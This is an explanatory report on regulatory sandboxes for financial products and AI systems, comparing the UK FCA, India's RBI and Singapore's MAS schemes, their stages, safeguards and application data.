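# Regulatory sandboxes for testing AI systems before release

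## What is a regulatory sandbox?

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a public authority supervises a firm's test of a new product before full release. The test runs for a limited time, under a plan that the authority and the firm agree on. Financial regulators built the first sandboxes, for products such as payment apps and automated investment advice. Health regulators, some US states and the European Union have since adopted the idea for artificial intelligence.

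The definitions of a regulatory sandbox below all describe a supervised test within limits. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers and markets, wrote the one that most later definitions resemble. Its *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) described a "safe space" where businesses can test products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". By "immediately", the FCA meant that it would postpone or scale down a firm's obligations, not abolish them. In 2020 the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states meet, added that the test should cover a limited part of a sector as well as a limited time, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Regulatory sandboxes and experimentation clauses as tools for better regulation*. The European Commission proposed a new recommendation on 9 September 2026, according to *National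 Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026), and the member states have since agreed one. It allows temporary exemptions from particular legal requirements inside a sandbox, The Brussels Times writes, so a sandbox can also operate without exemptions.

Both start-ups and established firms had reason to want a sandbox. A start-up without a licence had to pay for authorisation before it could find out whether anyone wanted its product. A licensed bank could sell its product, but the FCA might later decide that it broke a rule. The FCA argued that such uncertainty lengthens the time to market by about a third and lowers the valuation of young firms by about 15%. Those figures came from medical technology and biopharmaceuticals, so they are at best a loose guide to finance. The FCA set the scheme up to promote competition. It also wanted to learn how products behave and to build in safeguards early,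 but its main hope was that good products would reach customers sooner and at lower cost. People who now propose sandboxes as a way to catch dangerous AI have a somewhat different aim.

### The engineers' sandbox

Software engineers also use "sandbox" to mean a computing environment cut off from real systems, where they can run a program without its reaching real accounts, networks or customers. "Isolated test environment" is a less confusing name for this. In a regulatory sandbox, by contrast, the software may well reach real people and real money, since that is often the purpose of the test, but the firm may expose only a limited number of people to it, for a limited time and on set terms.

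The FCA illustrated the difference with the example of a firm that has written an algorithm to give investment advice. In a regulatory sandbox, the firm could offer the algorithm to a limited number of consumers, with human financial advisers reviewing each piece of advice before any transaction goes through. The firm would learn how people use the platform and how the algorithm compares with a human adviser. Alternatively, the firm could run the algorithm on public data sets, or on data from other firms, without entering the market. The FCA called this a "virtual sandbox" and thought that industry should build it. It saw no risk to consumers, but said a firm could not use the virtual sandbox to test consumers who are unaware of the test. People who know that nothing is at stake may not behave as they would with their own savings.

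A firm can use both kinds of sandbox, one after the other, but the shared name causes mistakes. In 2026 the EU adopted detailed rules for its AI sandboxes. The Greek business site newmoney, in *ΕΕ* ("EU"), explained their logic as the need to examine an unknown or potentially dangerous system in an isolated digital environment instead of on real infrastructure. That describes an engineers' sandbox. The EU's legal definition, quoted in Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* for the European Parliament's research service, expressly allows tests in real-world conditions. Anyone who confuses the two will expect a regulatory sandbox to contain a dangerous program, and a legal agreement cannot do that by itself.

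### Where the idea came from

The idea is slightly older than the FCA's proposal. In March 2015 Mark Walport, the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser, recommended in *FinTech Futures* that financial regulators borrow from clinical trials by letting firms pilot new products on actual customers, subject to ethical approval, an agreed protocol, a provisional licence and detailed oversight. The Budget of the same month took up the recommendation under the name "regulatory sandboxes" and gave the job to the FCA, according to a UK government case study, *Science advice driving innovation* (2025). Walport had asked for tests in "virtual and real situations". In the design it published in November 2015, the FCA took on the real tests and left the virtual ones to industry. It announced on 9 May 2016 that the sandbox was open to applications, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA’s regulatory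 sandbox opens to applications* (2016), although the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) puts the opening in June. Applications closed on 8 July. Of the 69 firms that applied, 24 met the criteria, according to the FCA's *Financial Conduct Authority unveils successful sandbox firms* (2016). Eighteen of those were about to start testing, and the other six, which were not ready, moved to the next round.

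### Three choices that describe a scheme

Sandboxes now differ a good deal, mostly in when the authority takes applications, which products it admits, and what it offers participating firms.

The FCA began by admitting firms in cohorts, which are groups admitted together after an application window closes. In its first year it ran two six-month test periods. Cohorts are easy to staff but can be slow for applicants. A firm that missed the deadline of 8 July 2016 had to wait until 21 November to apply, and the FCA expected the second cohort to start testing only in May 2017, about ten months after the missed deadline. That is a long wait for a software product. An always-open scheme, which regulators also call "on tap", accepts applications at any time. Applicants still need time to agree a plan with the authority, but they do not have to wait for a window.

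A thematic sandbox admits only products on a named subject. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) announced one for digital mental health technologies in November 2026. According to the MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), the sandbox will explore how to evaluate and regulate these technologies' approaches to safety. A theme can also be a technology. The European Blockchain Sandbox, which ran from 2023 to 2026, selected projects that used blockchain (a digital ledger that many parties keep jointly), often combined with AI or cloud computing.

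A theme-neutral sandbox is open to any product within the authority's remit, and the FCA's was theme-neutral from the beginning. Its first cohort included a travel insurer whose automated claims process let passengers book a new ticket on their phones straight after a cancelled flight, a tool that helped debt advisers compare solutions, a platform for selling shares in newly listed companies, and a property firm that promised an interest-free loan to customers whose homes did not sell within 90 days. All of these fell under financial services. The FCA admitted 24 of the 69 applicants, based on whether the product was new, whether consumers stood to benefit, whether the firm needed a sandbox and whether it had prepared adequately.

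Timing and theme vary independently. The FCA combined cohorts with an open subject, while the European Blockchain Sandbox combined cohorts with a fixed one.

Sandboxes vary most in what the authority offers. The lightest offer is advice. The European Blockchain Sandbox held 20 cross-border dialogues a year between innovators, regulators and legislators, on subjects from data protection to financial rules, according to Iberian Lawyer's *Bird & Bird advises on European Blockchain Sandbox report*. A firm could learn which laws applied to its product without testing it on anyone. An authority can also provide data and computing, or arrange for others to do so. In 2015, the FCA planned a virtual sandbox of this type, which it expected to help mostly small start-ups that could not build their own isolated test environment.

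Supervised live testing goes further by letting the firm try the product on real users or in a real market, within limits, while the authority watches. This was the core of the FCA's scheme. Each firm had a case officer who helped design the test and build in safeguards.

The last kind of offer is regulatory relief, which means any easing of a rule for the length of the test. Sandboxes are best known for this feature, but the FCA's version was narrower than that reputation suggests. The FCA most often used restricted authorisation, a licence that lets a firm carry out its test and no other business. It could also promise in a letter to take no enforcement action, but only if it was reasonably satisfied that the test did not breach its requirements, and the letter did not change the firm's liability to its customers. Only a waiver allowed what would otherwise have been a breach, and the FCA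 could not waive rules that came from EU law, which bound the UK at the time.

These offers have different preconditions. Regulators can give advice on almost anything, but live testing requires something that users can try. Relief is useful only if a rule restricts what the firm wants to do, so an AI developer who needs no licence to release a product gains little from a temporary one.

### Models, systems and two kinds of evaluation

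An AI model is the trained component that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI system is the product or application that people use, which a developer may build on a model. In a bank's chatbot for customers in debt, for example, the model composes the sentences. The system also includes the bank's instructions to the model, the link to the customer's account, a filter that blocks certain answers, and perhaps a human adviser who takes over hard cases. If the bank removes the filter, the system changes even though the model stays the same, and test results from the old system are no longer a very good guide to the new one.

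Many models do a single job, such as estimating from a loan application how likely the borrower is to default. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT are a familiar example. The same model could write the debt chatbot's replies, summarise a patient's notes and look for errors in a computer program.

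A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do when testers try to draw out its full ability, including dangerous abilities. For example, in an isolated test environment, testers might give a model hacking tools and many attempts to break into a mock company network. If the model fails, the result is hard to interpret, because better tools or instructions might have got it further. These tests do not involve customers.

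A safety evaluation tests whether a model or system behaves acceptably and whether its safeguards hold. Testers might pose as customers of the debt chatbot, some desperate and others trying to trick it, and count how often it recommends a ruinous loan or reveals someone else's balance. The FCA's investment-advice example, in which human advisers review the algorithm's recommendations, is fairly close to a safety evaluation of a system, carried out on real customers. The FCA's 2015 design includes nothing like a capability evaluation.

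That gap is related to how the FCA meant to keep its tests harmless. The FCA required tests to be limited in scale so that none could put the financial system at risk. It also considered requiring firms to compensate customers for any losses and to show beforehand that they had the capital to do so. Both measures suit a product whose use is known in advance, whose harm grows with the number of customers, and whose victims can be fully compensated with money. The debt chatbot fits this description reasonably well. A bank could offer it to a few hundred customers for six months, have a human adviser check its answers, and compensate customers for its mistakes.

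A general-purpose model is much harder to fit into a sandbox. It has no single use that a firm and an authority could write into a plan, and if it can break into networks, it could harm people who were never customers of anyone in the test. A cap on the number of users would still limit some risks, such as bad advice, but one malicious user might be enough to cause other harms. Financial regulators built sandboxes to try a product of known use on a limited number of customers. How much of that approach applies to AI systems, and does any of it apply to the models underneath them?

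## How does a financial product go through a sandbox?

The FCA and India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), take a product through much the same stages. A firm applies, and the authority decides whether it is eligible. The firm and the authority then agree a sandbox plan, which sets the aims, methods, limits, safeguards and length of the test. The firm tries the product on real customers, reports the results, and either moves into the ordinary market or withdraws. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* lists the stages and their time limits, and the RBI's *Enabling Framework for Regulatory Sandbox* (2024) describes them at greater length.

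### Application and eligibility

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* still include the four tests that the first cohort faced, on novelty, benefit to consumers, readiness and need for the sandbox. A fifth test requires the product to fall within the FCA's remit and be meant for the UK market. An applicant is less likely to pass the test of need if it already has a supervisor at the FCA who could answer its question, has a large compliance department, or could learn what it wants to know without live testing. The FCA also discourages applications from firms that want its endorsement more than its help.

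The RBI has similar requirements. A product must fill a gap in the market, be subject to a rule that stops the firm from offering it widely, or be an important innovation that no rule covers yet. It must also be technologically ready for the wider market, and the firm must share the results of any earlier trials. The RBI supplies neither data nor a place to run early tests, so it expects the firm to have completed them already.

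The RBI examines the firm itself more closely. An applicant needs a net worth of at least 1 million rupees (roughly US$12,000), a satisfactory credit history and directors who pass a "fit and proper" test of their honesty and competence. These requirements are light for a bank, but they exclude founders who have no money.

Both authorities rule out some products. The RBI's list includes cryptocurrency services, credit registries and chain marketing. The FCA does not allow tests of deposit-taking, insurance underwriting or running certain trading venues. In its 2022 guide for applicants, the FCA said this was because these services and their rules are complex.

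The FCA gives no detailed feedback to applicants it rejects at the first stage, and they cannot appeal. The RBI's decision is also final, and a rejected firm must wait six months before applying again with the same or a similar product.

### Agreeing the sandbox plan

A firm brings a draft plan and works through it with the authority's staff. The FCA wants clear objectives, limits and success criteria. In India, the RBI's FinTech department settles the design with the firm over several rounds. Together they write down the test scenarios, the expected results, and the measures by which the RBI will judge benefits and risks. The firm must also say in advance how it will wind the product down if the test fails and expand if it succeeds.

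The time limits of the two schemes are fairly close.

| Stage | FCA | Reserve Bank of India |
|---|---|---|
| First screening | 2–3 weeks | about 1 month |
| Full assessment | 8–12 weeks | up to 1½ months |
| Preparing the test | about 4 weeks, plus any time needed for a licence | 1½ months |
| Live testing | around 6 months | at most 5 months |
| After the test | firm sends its final report within 3 months | RBI evaluates the results in about 1 month |

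A firm in the UK needs about 14 to 19 weeks to reach its first test customer, and longer if it has to obtain a licence. A firm in India needs about four months. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) allows nine months for everything after the first screening. It allowed seven until February 2024, when it lengthened the process after four and a half years of experience and feedback from firms. The RBI calls all its time limits indicative, so they are closer to targets than deadlines.

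### Testing, reporting and leaving

During the test, an Indian firm reports its results to the RBI every fortnight. The FCA also monitors tests closely, but the plan sets when the firm reports. At the end of an FCA test, the firm writes the regulator a final report on the test's aim and results. The RBI assesses the firm's results itself, decides whether the product is "viable and acceptable", and announces on its website which products passed.

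The steps after a successful test differ between Britain and India. A British firm that needed a licence for its test already holds a restricted one and applies to the FCA to remove the restrictions. An Indian firm must tell its customers that the test is over and take them off the service. Its regulatory relief expires, and it may offer the product again only if it meets all the ordinary rules. If it wants more time in the sandbox, it must ask at least a month before the end and give reasons.

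A firm can also leave early. The RBI lets it withdraw with one month's notice if it first meets its obligations to its customers. For example, a customer who has paid for something through the test service must not lose the money because the firm withdraws.

### What the authority can relax

Each form of regulatory relief has a legal limit. Restricted authorisation, for example, is a licence that covers only the test, and the FCA may limit the number or type of customers the firm can serve under it. The process is lighter than for a full licence, but the firm pays the same fee and must have the restricted licence before the test begins.

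In individual guidance, the FCA explains how it would interpret its requirements in a firm's test, without changing any rules. This helps a firm that is willing to comply but does not know what compliance would mean for a new product. For early-stage products, the FCA offers a weaker version called an informal steer. The firm relies on a steer at its own risk, because senior FCA staff may not have reviewed it and the FCA reserves the right to change its mind.

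A waiver changes a rule for one firm and one test, but the FCA can waive only its own rules, not national or international law. If neither guidance nor a waiver is suitable, the FCA can issue a no-enforcement letter, which lasts only as long as the test and does not stop customers from bringing a claim.

The RBI decides case by case which requirements to relax. Its examples are liquidity (how much ready cash a firm must hold), board composition, management experience, financial soundness and track record. Nearly all of these concern the firm rather than the product, and they are the requirements a young company is most likely to fail even if its product works well.

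The framework is less clear about statute. The RBI lists "statutory restrictions" among the things it may relax and "statutory requirements" among those it may not, and adds that it cannot provide any legal waivers. This most likely means that the RBI can ease its own rules but not an act of parliament.

Neither the RBI nor the FCA will set aside legislation or release a firm from its liability to customers. The RBI also names the rules that every firm must follow throughout the test, which cover customer privacy, secure storage of payment data, keeping data in India, transaction security, and customer identity checks to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. In the UK, the main duties on data protection and money laundering are in legislation, so the FCA cannot waive them.

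The two authorities broadly relax the rules where keeping the test small gives similar protection, and keep the others in force. Neither explains its choices this way, but the pattern is sensible. Limiting the number of customers also limits the damage if a firm keeps too little cash. It does much less for a customer whose identity documents have leaked, and nothing for the victims of a criminal who launders money through the test.

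### The safeguards and the harm each prevents

The first step is to set limits on the test, which the RBI calls "boundary conditions". Its examples are start and end dates, the type of customer, the number of customers or merchants, a ceiling on transactions or on the cash a customer may hold, and a cap on customers' losses. Each limits a different part of the damage. For example, a ceiling on transactions protects each customer from a ruinous error, and a cap on the number of customers keeps a small error from reaching everyone.

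Disclosure protects people from unknowingly taking a risk. In India, a firm must tell test customers about the possible risks and the compensation available, and it must get their explicit consent, preferably in a language they understand. Customers must also be able to withdraw their consent and leave the test. These rules protect customers' freedom to choose more than their money, since someone can consent to a test and still lose money.

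Redress compensates customers for losses that still occur. The FCA looks less favourably on an applicant that could not compensate its customers properly. A right to compensation is worth little if the firm has run out of money, so both authorities look for funds to back it. The FCA does not require capital when a firm applies, but the firm must have it before the FCA grants final authorisation. The RBI requires liability insurance from the start of testing until three months after the firm leaves the sandbox. This insurance matters more because the RBI may relax its requirements on liquidity and financial soundness.

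The RBI can end a test at any time to keep a known problem from growing. It can do so if the product is not achieving its purpose on the agreed schedule, or if the firm breaks the conditions, acts against its customers' interests, gives false information, suffers a data breach or fails to fix technical defects. The fortnightly reports give the RBI a regular chance to notice these problems, but a fault that spreads within hours could cause harm between reports unless the firm alerts the RBI.

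### A payment without a network

OfflinePay, a product of HDFC Bank and the Swedish company Crunchfish, shows how these limits work in practice. A digital payment normally requires the customer or the merchant to be online. OfflinePay was meant to work when both were offline, such as in a village with poor coverage, an underground station or a crowded fair. The merchant received an instant confirmation, but the transaction settled only when either phone was back online.

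That delay was the main new risk. A shopkeeper might hand over goods for a payment that later failed, or a customer might try to spend the same money twice before the bank could see either payment. The partners built the product as a protected phone app that used cryptographic keys to show that a payment was genuine. A test would have to show whether this worked with ordinary people and phones.

HDFC Bank applied through a route for retail payments products that the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) had opened in October 2021, according to the RBI's selection notice. The RBI selected the product on 5 September 2022, and the pilot began on 13 February 2023. The bank planned to run it for four months in at least 16 cities and towns and capped each offline payment at 200 rupees, about US$2.40 at the time (HDFC Bank, 2023). Customers and merchants of other banks could join through an invitation link,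 and a second bank, IDFC First, took part so that the partners could test payments between banks.

The cap makes the largest loss on any one payment easy to work out, but the total also depends on how many payments are waiting to be settled:

*largest unsettled total = number of customers × unsettled payments per customer × cap per payment*

If 1,000 customers each made five offline payments of 200 rupees before anyone reconnected, the unsettled total would be 1 million rupees. HDFC Bank could easily absorb that, but it would equal the entire net worth of a start-up that had only the minimum the RBI now requires. With 10,000 customers, the total would be ten times as large. HDFC Bank's announcement included no limit on the number of customers or on how many payments each could leave unsettled. During the pilot, Crunchfish wrote that the numbers of payers and merchants had risen significantly.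 Capping only the value of each payment would not have stopped the total from rising with them.

OfflinePay left the sandbox in December 2023, according to Business Standard. This was fifteen months after its selection and almost ten months after its four-month pilot began, although the Reserve Bank of India's framework still allowed only seven months for the whole process. In its exit notice, the bank said it had evaluated the product against the agreed scenarios and expected outcomes, and that banks and other regulated firms may consider adopting it if they follow the applicable rules. The notice gives no count of customers, payments, failures or losses, so outsiders can't tell by how much OfflinePay passed or how often a payment failed to settle.

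The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) has since worded a verdict more carefully. When a platform for financing small suppliers left a later sandbox round in August 2025, the RBI called it viable "within the boundary conditions defined during testing". That qualification is fair, because a product that works with payments of 200 rupees may attract different kinds of fraudsters at 20,000.

### Counting the exposure

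All of these safeguards rest on the assumption that the authority can count what is at stake and keep it below a chosen limit. The RBI, for example, decides how much insurance a firm needs by considering the largest exposure to a single customer, the number of claims expected during the policy, and the number that could arise from a single event. It includes the last figure because many losses can occur at once, such as when a flaw in a payment app affects every user on the same day.

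The assumption is reasonable for most financial products, where a firm can repay what its customers lose, as long as the harm stays with people who joined the test. The calculation for OfflinePay would have been much less useful if one faulty payment could have brought down the payment system for people outside the test, because capping each payment at 200 rupees would not have limited that harm.

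### Singapore's three routes

If an authority can set the limits before firms apply, it has less to negotiate and can admit them faster. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, created a separate route that works this way. Its original Sandbox, launched in 2016, tailors the conditions to each product, so MAS has to review every application at length. Conventus Law (2019) describes the original Sandbox as the route for more complex business models and for activities whose risks MAS needs more time to understand.

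Sandbox Express followed in August 2019. Under the *Sandbox Express Guidelines* (2019) from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), a firm accepts a standard set of conditions, and MAS aims to answer within 21 days of receiving a complete application. MAS assesses only whether the people behind the firm are fit and proper, and whether the product is technologically innovative and brings new benefits. If an application proves complex, MAS moves it to the original Sandbox.

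The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Consultation Paper on Sandbox Express* (2018) proposed limits that varied by activity. An insurance broker could complete at most 1,000 transactions and could not hold customers' money. A firm that sent money abroad could have no more than S$100,000 in transit at any time, which capped the unsettled total rather than the size of each payment. The operator of a securities market could handle up to S$5 billion in trades, but only for institutions and other investors who were not private individuals. This limit was much higher because these customers could better protect themselves.

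MAS had proposed a maximum of six months for these tests but settled on nine. It wanted to allow for unexpected delays and give itself more time to deal with regulatory problems during a test, according to Quek, Chiam and colleagues (2019), in *MAS launches sandbox express for insurance brokers, recognised market operators*. Another weakness of standard conditions is that they depend on the law behind them. MAS withdrew the route for money transfers in January 2020, five months after the launch, because a new payments act was about to replace the law under which it had written the conditions. Only the routes for insurance broking and organised markets remained.

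Customers bear some of the risk of the faster process. Before they join, they must acknowledge in writing that the firm is exempt from some of the usual requirements, that the service may stop, and that they cannot use Singapore's dispute resolution scheme for financial customers. MAS does not supervise the firms it exempts from licensing, and it is unlikely to inspect licensed ones on site without good cause. Firms send a progress report every two months, compared with every two weeks in India. This light oversight is defensible if the risks are low and well understood, but if MAS has misjudged them, it may find out late.

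Sandbox Plus, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) launched on 1 January 2022, concerns funding and access more than risk. Before then, MAS admitted a product only if it had seen nothing similar in Singapore. Sandbox Plus accepts early adopters of a technology as well as the first firm to use it. The first firm can apply for the sandbox and a grant together. The grant covers half of the eligible costs up to S$500,000, according to Clifford Chance (2021), and MAS pays it in three parts as the firm meets certain conditions. MAS also offers to introduce eligible firms to investors.

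Express is the only one of the three routes that speeds up entry on the basis of lower risk. The product's technology can be new as long as the activity is familiar. For example, MAS knows what can go wrong when an insurance broker makes a mistake, even if the broker uses a new algorithm. If nobody yet knows what a product might do, MAS has no standard conditions to offer, and the firm has to take the slower route.

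## What changes when a sandbox takes any product at any time?

Singapore shortened the wait for familiar activities by fixing the conditions in advance. India's RBI and Britain's FCA took the simpler step of replacing cohorts with year-round applications. The RBI also stopped limiting applications to set themes, a restriction the FCA never had.

### India gives up its themes

The RBI ran four thematic cohorts from 2019, on retail payments, cross-border payments, lending to small businesses, and financial fraud. In October 2021 it began accepting applications at any time for themes whose cohorts had closed, and OfflinePay entered the sandbox this way. In October 2023 it announced a cohort with a deadline but no theme. Since 9 April 2025, firms have been able to apply with any product within the RBI's remit at any time.

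The RBI published its record up to then with that last announcement. The table below adds the one product that has since left the theme-neutral cohort.

| Round | Applications | Shortlisted for testing | Left successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail payments | 32 | 6 | 6 |
| Cross-border payments | 27 | 8 | 4 |
| Small-business lending | 22 | 8 | 5 |
| Financial fraud | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Theme-neutral cohort | 22 | 5 | 1 |
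| On tap, closed themes (to April 2025) | 11 | 3 | 2 |

Across the four thematic cohorts, the RBI shortlisted 28 of 90 applicants (31%), and 18 of the 28 passed. In the theme-neutral cohort, it shortlisted 5 of 22 (23%). In August 2025 it found one of the five products viable, the platform for financing small suppliers, but did not say whether the other four failed or withdrew. This low pass rate could be due to chance. Only half the products passed in two of the thematic cohorts, and at that rate, a group of five would produce one pass or none almost one time in five.

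Firms could bring any product to the theme-neutral cohort, but surprisingly the RBI received no more applications for it than for the small-business lending cohort, and ten fewer than for the retail payments cohort. The on-tap route for closed themes drew 11 applications in three and a half years, about one every four months. The keenest firms may have already applied while each theme was current, or firms may put off applying when there is no deadline. The figures can't separate these explanations, but they give little support to the idea that themes and deadlines kept Indian firms away.

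The RBI (2025) gave general reasons for the change, citing its own experience, feedback from stakeholders, and a wish to keep pace with financial technology and its regulation. It does not appear to have announced any exits from the theme-neutral route since. In September 2026 its governor, Sanjay Malhotra, was still urging firms to use sandboxes early instead of growing first and seeking forgiveness later, according to IANS's *Fintechs should not outrun regulation, transparency can enable faster, durable scale* (2026).

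### Britain gives up its deadlines

The FCA announced its seventh cohort, of 13 firms, in June 2021, and on 2 August it opened the sandbox to applications all year round. The idea came partly from the Kalifa Review, an independent review of British financial technology, which had recommended rolling access. The FCA said that cohorts had suited the early years and that firms could now apply "at the right point in their development lifecycle", according to Neopay's *FCA opens sandbox for year-round applications*. The FCA also hoped to make decisions faster, according to FinTech Alliance's *FCA puts an end to cohorts* (2021).

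Besides rolling access, the review recommended support for interesting products even if they were not the first of their kind, according to City A.M.'s *Kalifa Review*. The FCA adopted rolling access but kept its novelty test.

Insurtech UK, a trade body for insurance technology firms, had lobbied for the change. It expected start-ups to face less time pressure and hoped that more firms would sign up, according to Insurance Times' *Insurtech UK says the rolling sandbox has always been a ’historic policy objective’* (2021). Sign-ups did not rise, at least for several years. The FCA (2026) released the figures in May 2026 in reply to a freedom-of-information request, and this report calculates its percentages and cohort totals from them.

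| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts 1 to 7 (2016–2021) | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the cohorts, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| January to December 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

(The two rows that include 2023 overlap by nine months, so they can't be added together.)

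When the FCA took applications in cohorts, it received about 100 a year. After the change it received about half as many each year, until the number rose to 142 in 2025/26. The open timetable may not have caused the drop, since the pandemic, the supply of investment and the FCA's other services for new firms could all have contributed. The rise also has a likely cause outside the sandbox, which is a new licensing regime for crypto firms. Firms in payments and digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, made 41% of that year's applications. The FCA's *Theme 4*, a page of performance figures, suggests that some of them wanted help before September 2026, when crypto firms could start applying for the new licences.

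### Why the acceptance rate is hard to read

A fall from 33% to 10% looks like much stricter selection, but the figures can't prove that.

The 3% is the least reliable number in the table. The FCA got the figure of two acceptances by subtracting the 166 firms in the cohorts from a published total of 168 up to the end of 2022, which also appears in its *Innovation Hub* (2023), rather than by counting the firms directly. If the FCA counted cohort firms even slightly differently in the two totals, the remainder could be far off. Brandon Wong of the law firm Burges Salmon reports in *Regulatory Sandbox update* that the FCA had accepted 13 firms out of 48 applications since August 2021. The table has 77 applications by the end of 2022, so Wong's count probably dates from before then, yet it already includes more than six times as many acceptances. The ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes* gives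 22 acceptances under the open model, and the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox accepted firms* names 34 firms for 2021 to 2025. An acceptance rate of about a quarter is more believable for the first year or so than 3%.

Timing distorts the later rows because the FCA adds a firm to its public list only once testing begins, and some applications were still awaiting a decision when it compiled the figures. This matters little for a cohort, since the FCA eventually decides every case in it, but in a rolling scheme each year's total includes recent applicants who have not had time to succeed.

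The effect can be large. According to the FCA's *Innovation Insights* of April 2026, the FCA received 194 applications in calendar year 2025 to the sandbox and to Innovation Pathways, its advice service. Of these, 49%, or about 95, were for the sandbox. If the FCA counted applications the same way in both publications, at least 47 of the 142 applications in 2025/26 must have arrived between January and March 2026. The FCA takes 10 to 15 weeks to decide, so most of those firms could not have started a test by the end of March. Excluding applications from those three months leaves 14 acceptances out of at most 95 applications, a rate of 15% or slightly more.

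That is still only about half the rate of the cohort years, so the fall is probably real, though smaller than it first appears. It doesn't necessarily mean that the FCA raised its standards. In 2024/25, also under the open model, it accepted 31%, almost the same share as in the cohort years. Applications then nearly tripled while the number of accepted firms stayed about level, as would be expected if staff could supervise only about 15 tests a year. The FCA attributes the lower rate to the higher volume and to firms using other kinds of support where those suited them better.

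The FCA's reasons for refusal suggest another explanation. In 59% of the refusals the applicant did not need the sandbox, and in 58% the product was not genuinely innovative (many applications failed both tests). Neither criterion is new, but novelty gets harder to achieve as more products enter a market. The FCA now often rejects international money transfers, "buy now, pay later" credit and budgeting tools that resemble existing ones. Its first cohorts included several such products, and a firm that proposed one of them today might well fail the innovation test.

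### How long firms wait

The FCA planned to run two cohorts a year but ran seven in about five years, or one every ten months. A firm that became ready at a random moment would have waited about five months on average if the cohorts had been evenly spaced, and longer if they were not. That wait is expensive for a start-up that is paying staff and earning nothing.

India's theme-neutral cohort was slower still. The RBI announced it in October 2023, named the five firms in July 2024 and reported the result in August 2025. A firm with a new idea in November 2024 could not have applied unless its product fitted one of the closed themes, because the round was full and the next one had not been announced.

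Deadlines can also lead firms to apply before they are ready, as happened with the six firms that had to move from the FCA's first cohort to its second. Under the open model, such a firm can finish preparing and apply a month later.

Accepting applications at any time doesn't shorten the delays that follow them. If a British firm needs a restricted licence, the FCA allows another 6 to 12 months after its decision, which is longer than the average wait for a cohort ever was. The change therefore most helps firms that already have a licence or don't need one, such as a bank with a new advice tool or a company that sells compliance software. An unlicensed lender saves the same five months but still has a long wait for its licence.

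If staff time limits how many firms a sandbox can support, taking applications at any time won't raise that number. The FCA seems to have handled the rise in demand by rejecting more firms, which at least gives them an early answer. If a regulator accepted every firm that qualified, a queue would soon form, and firms would be waiting again, now without a published date.

### Comparing applicants

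When an application window closes, a regulator can compare all the applications and pick the best. With rolling applications, it has to judge each product as it comes. The FCA says it decides case by case, against its eligibility criteria. This is fairer in one respect, since a good product can't lose its place because a better one arrived in the same month. But a regulator that can supervise 15 tests a year has to guess in June whether a more useful product will apply in November. If it accepts too many products early, it runs out of case officers, but if it reserves places for later, it may turn away good firms and leave those places unfilled.

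When a sandbox admits products in cohorts, the regulator has to assess many applications at once. The FCA had 99 for its fifth cohort, and India's insurance regulator received more than 350 over its first two, according to Mondaq's *IRDAI's Regulatory Sandbox Regulations 2025*. But the regulator knows when the work is coming and can borrow staff for it. Rolling applications spread the work over time, though not evenly. The FCA, for example, had a busy first quarter in 2026.

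A theme-neutral scheme also needs a wider range of expertise than a thematic cohort, where a few specialists can assess every application. The FCA's list for 2021 to 2025 has 34 firms, including one that lets parents spread nursery fees over four years, one that offers insurance-backed cover for reproductive health, and one that is building a market for hourly certificates of renewable electricity. The FCA's case officers could not have prepared for nursery fees and electricity certificates together, and what they learned from one would have helped little with the other.

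### Who chooses the subjects

Those products are also the best argument for theme neutrality. A regulator chooses a theme from what it already thinks important, so a thematic scheme will tend to miss whatever the regulator has not yet noticed. Probably nobody at the FCA, for example, would have proposed a round on nursery fees. India's insurance regulator accepted only specific categories of innovation until 2025. It now takes ideas from any part of the insurance business, though it still will not relax rules such as those on capital and solvency.

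Most theme-neutral schemes still suggest themes. With its April 2025 announcement, the RBI published a list of topics, for guidance only, that included AI, digital lending, climate risk, and the tracking of "mule" accounts, which criminals use to move stolen money. The FCA encourages applications on AI and quantum technology, financial inclusion and open finance, but says it will consider others. Its 2021 guide for applicants seems to have gone further. According to Neopay, the guide asked for innovations related to a theme the FCA was particularly focused on, just as the FCA was opening the sandbox all year. A small firm that reads such a list may wrongly conclude that a product on another subject has no chance.

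When a sandbox has no theme, applicants choose the subjects, and they have their own biases. Of the applications to the FCA's sandbox and advice service in 2025, 35% concerned payments and digital assets, 4% general insurance and protection, and 1% pensions. Pensions probably have more problems worth testing than that 1% implies. Founders and investors go where they expect growth, and firms ask for help when the law is about to change. Accepting any product at any time has not brought in enough established firms, and the FCA now wants to attract more of them, particularly in general insurance and wholesale markets, where banks and other institutions deal with one another.

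### Why thematic rounds survive

On 26 November 2025, four years after it had stopped using cohorts, the FCA opened applications for a cohort of stablecoin issuers. Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the pound. The FCA received 20 applications by the deadline of 18 January 2026 and chose four firms, including the financial app company Revolut. The always-open sandbox kept running alongside the cohort. AI Live Testing, the FCA's scheme for AI in financial services, is another round limited to one theme.

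The FCA had published draft rules for stablecoin issuers and used the stablecoin round to see how they worked in practice. It asked each applicant to align its test plan with the draft, including the proposals on how customers redeem their tokens and how issuers manage the assets behind them. Because several firms tried the same rules at about the same time, the FCA could tell whether a difficulty came from one firm's design or from the rule itself. This would have been harder if firms had applied at different times with different products. The FCA says it plans more cohorts in 2026 because they build "comparable evidence on how policy proposals work in practice".

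An always-open scheme collects that sort of evidence slowly and by accident. At least four of the 34 firms on the FCA's list for 2021 to 2025 worked on digital identity, so the FCA could learn something about the subject. But it did not recruit them as a group to test one set of draft rules, and they didn't have to measure the same things. A regulator that must settle its rules by a certain date also can't wait for suitable firms to apply.

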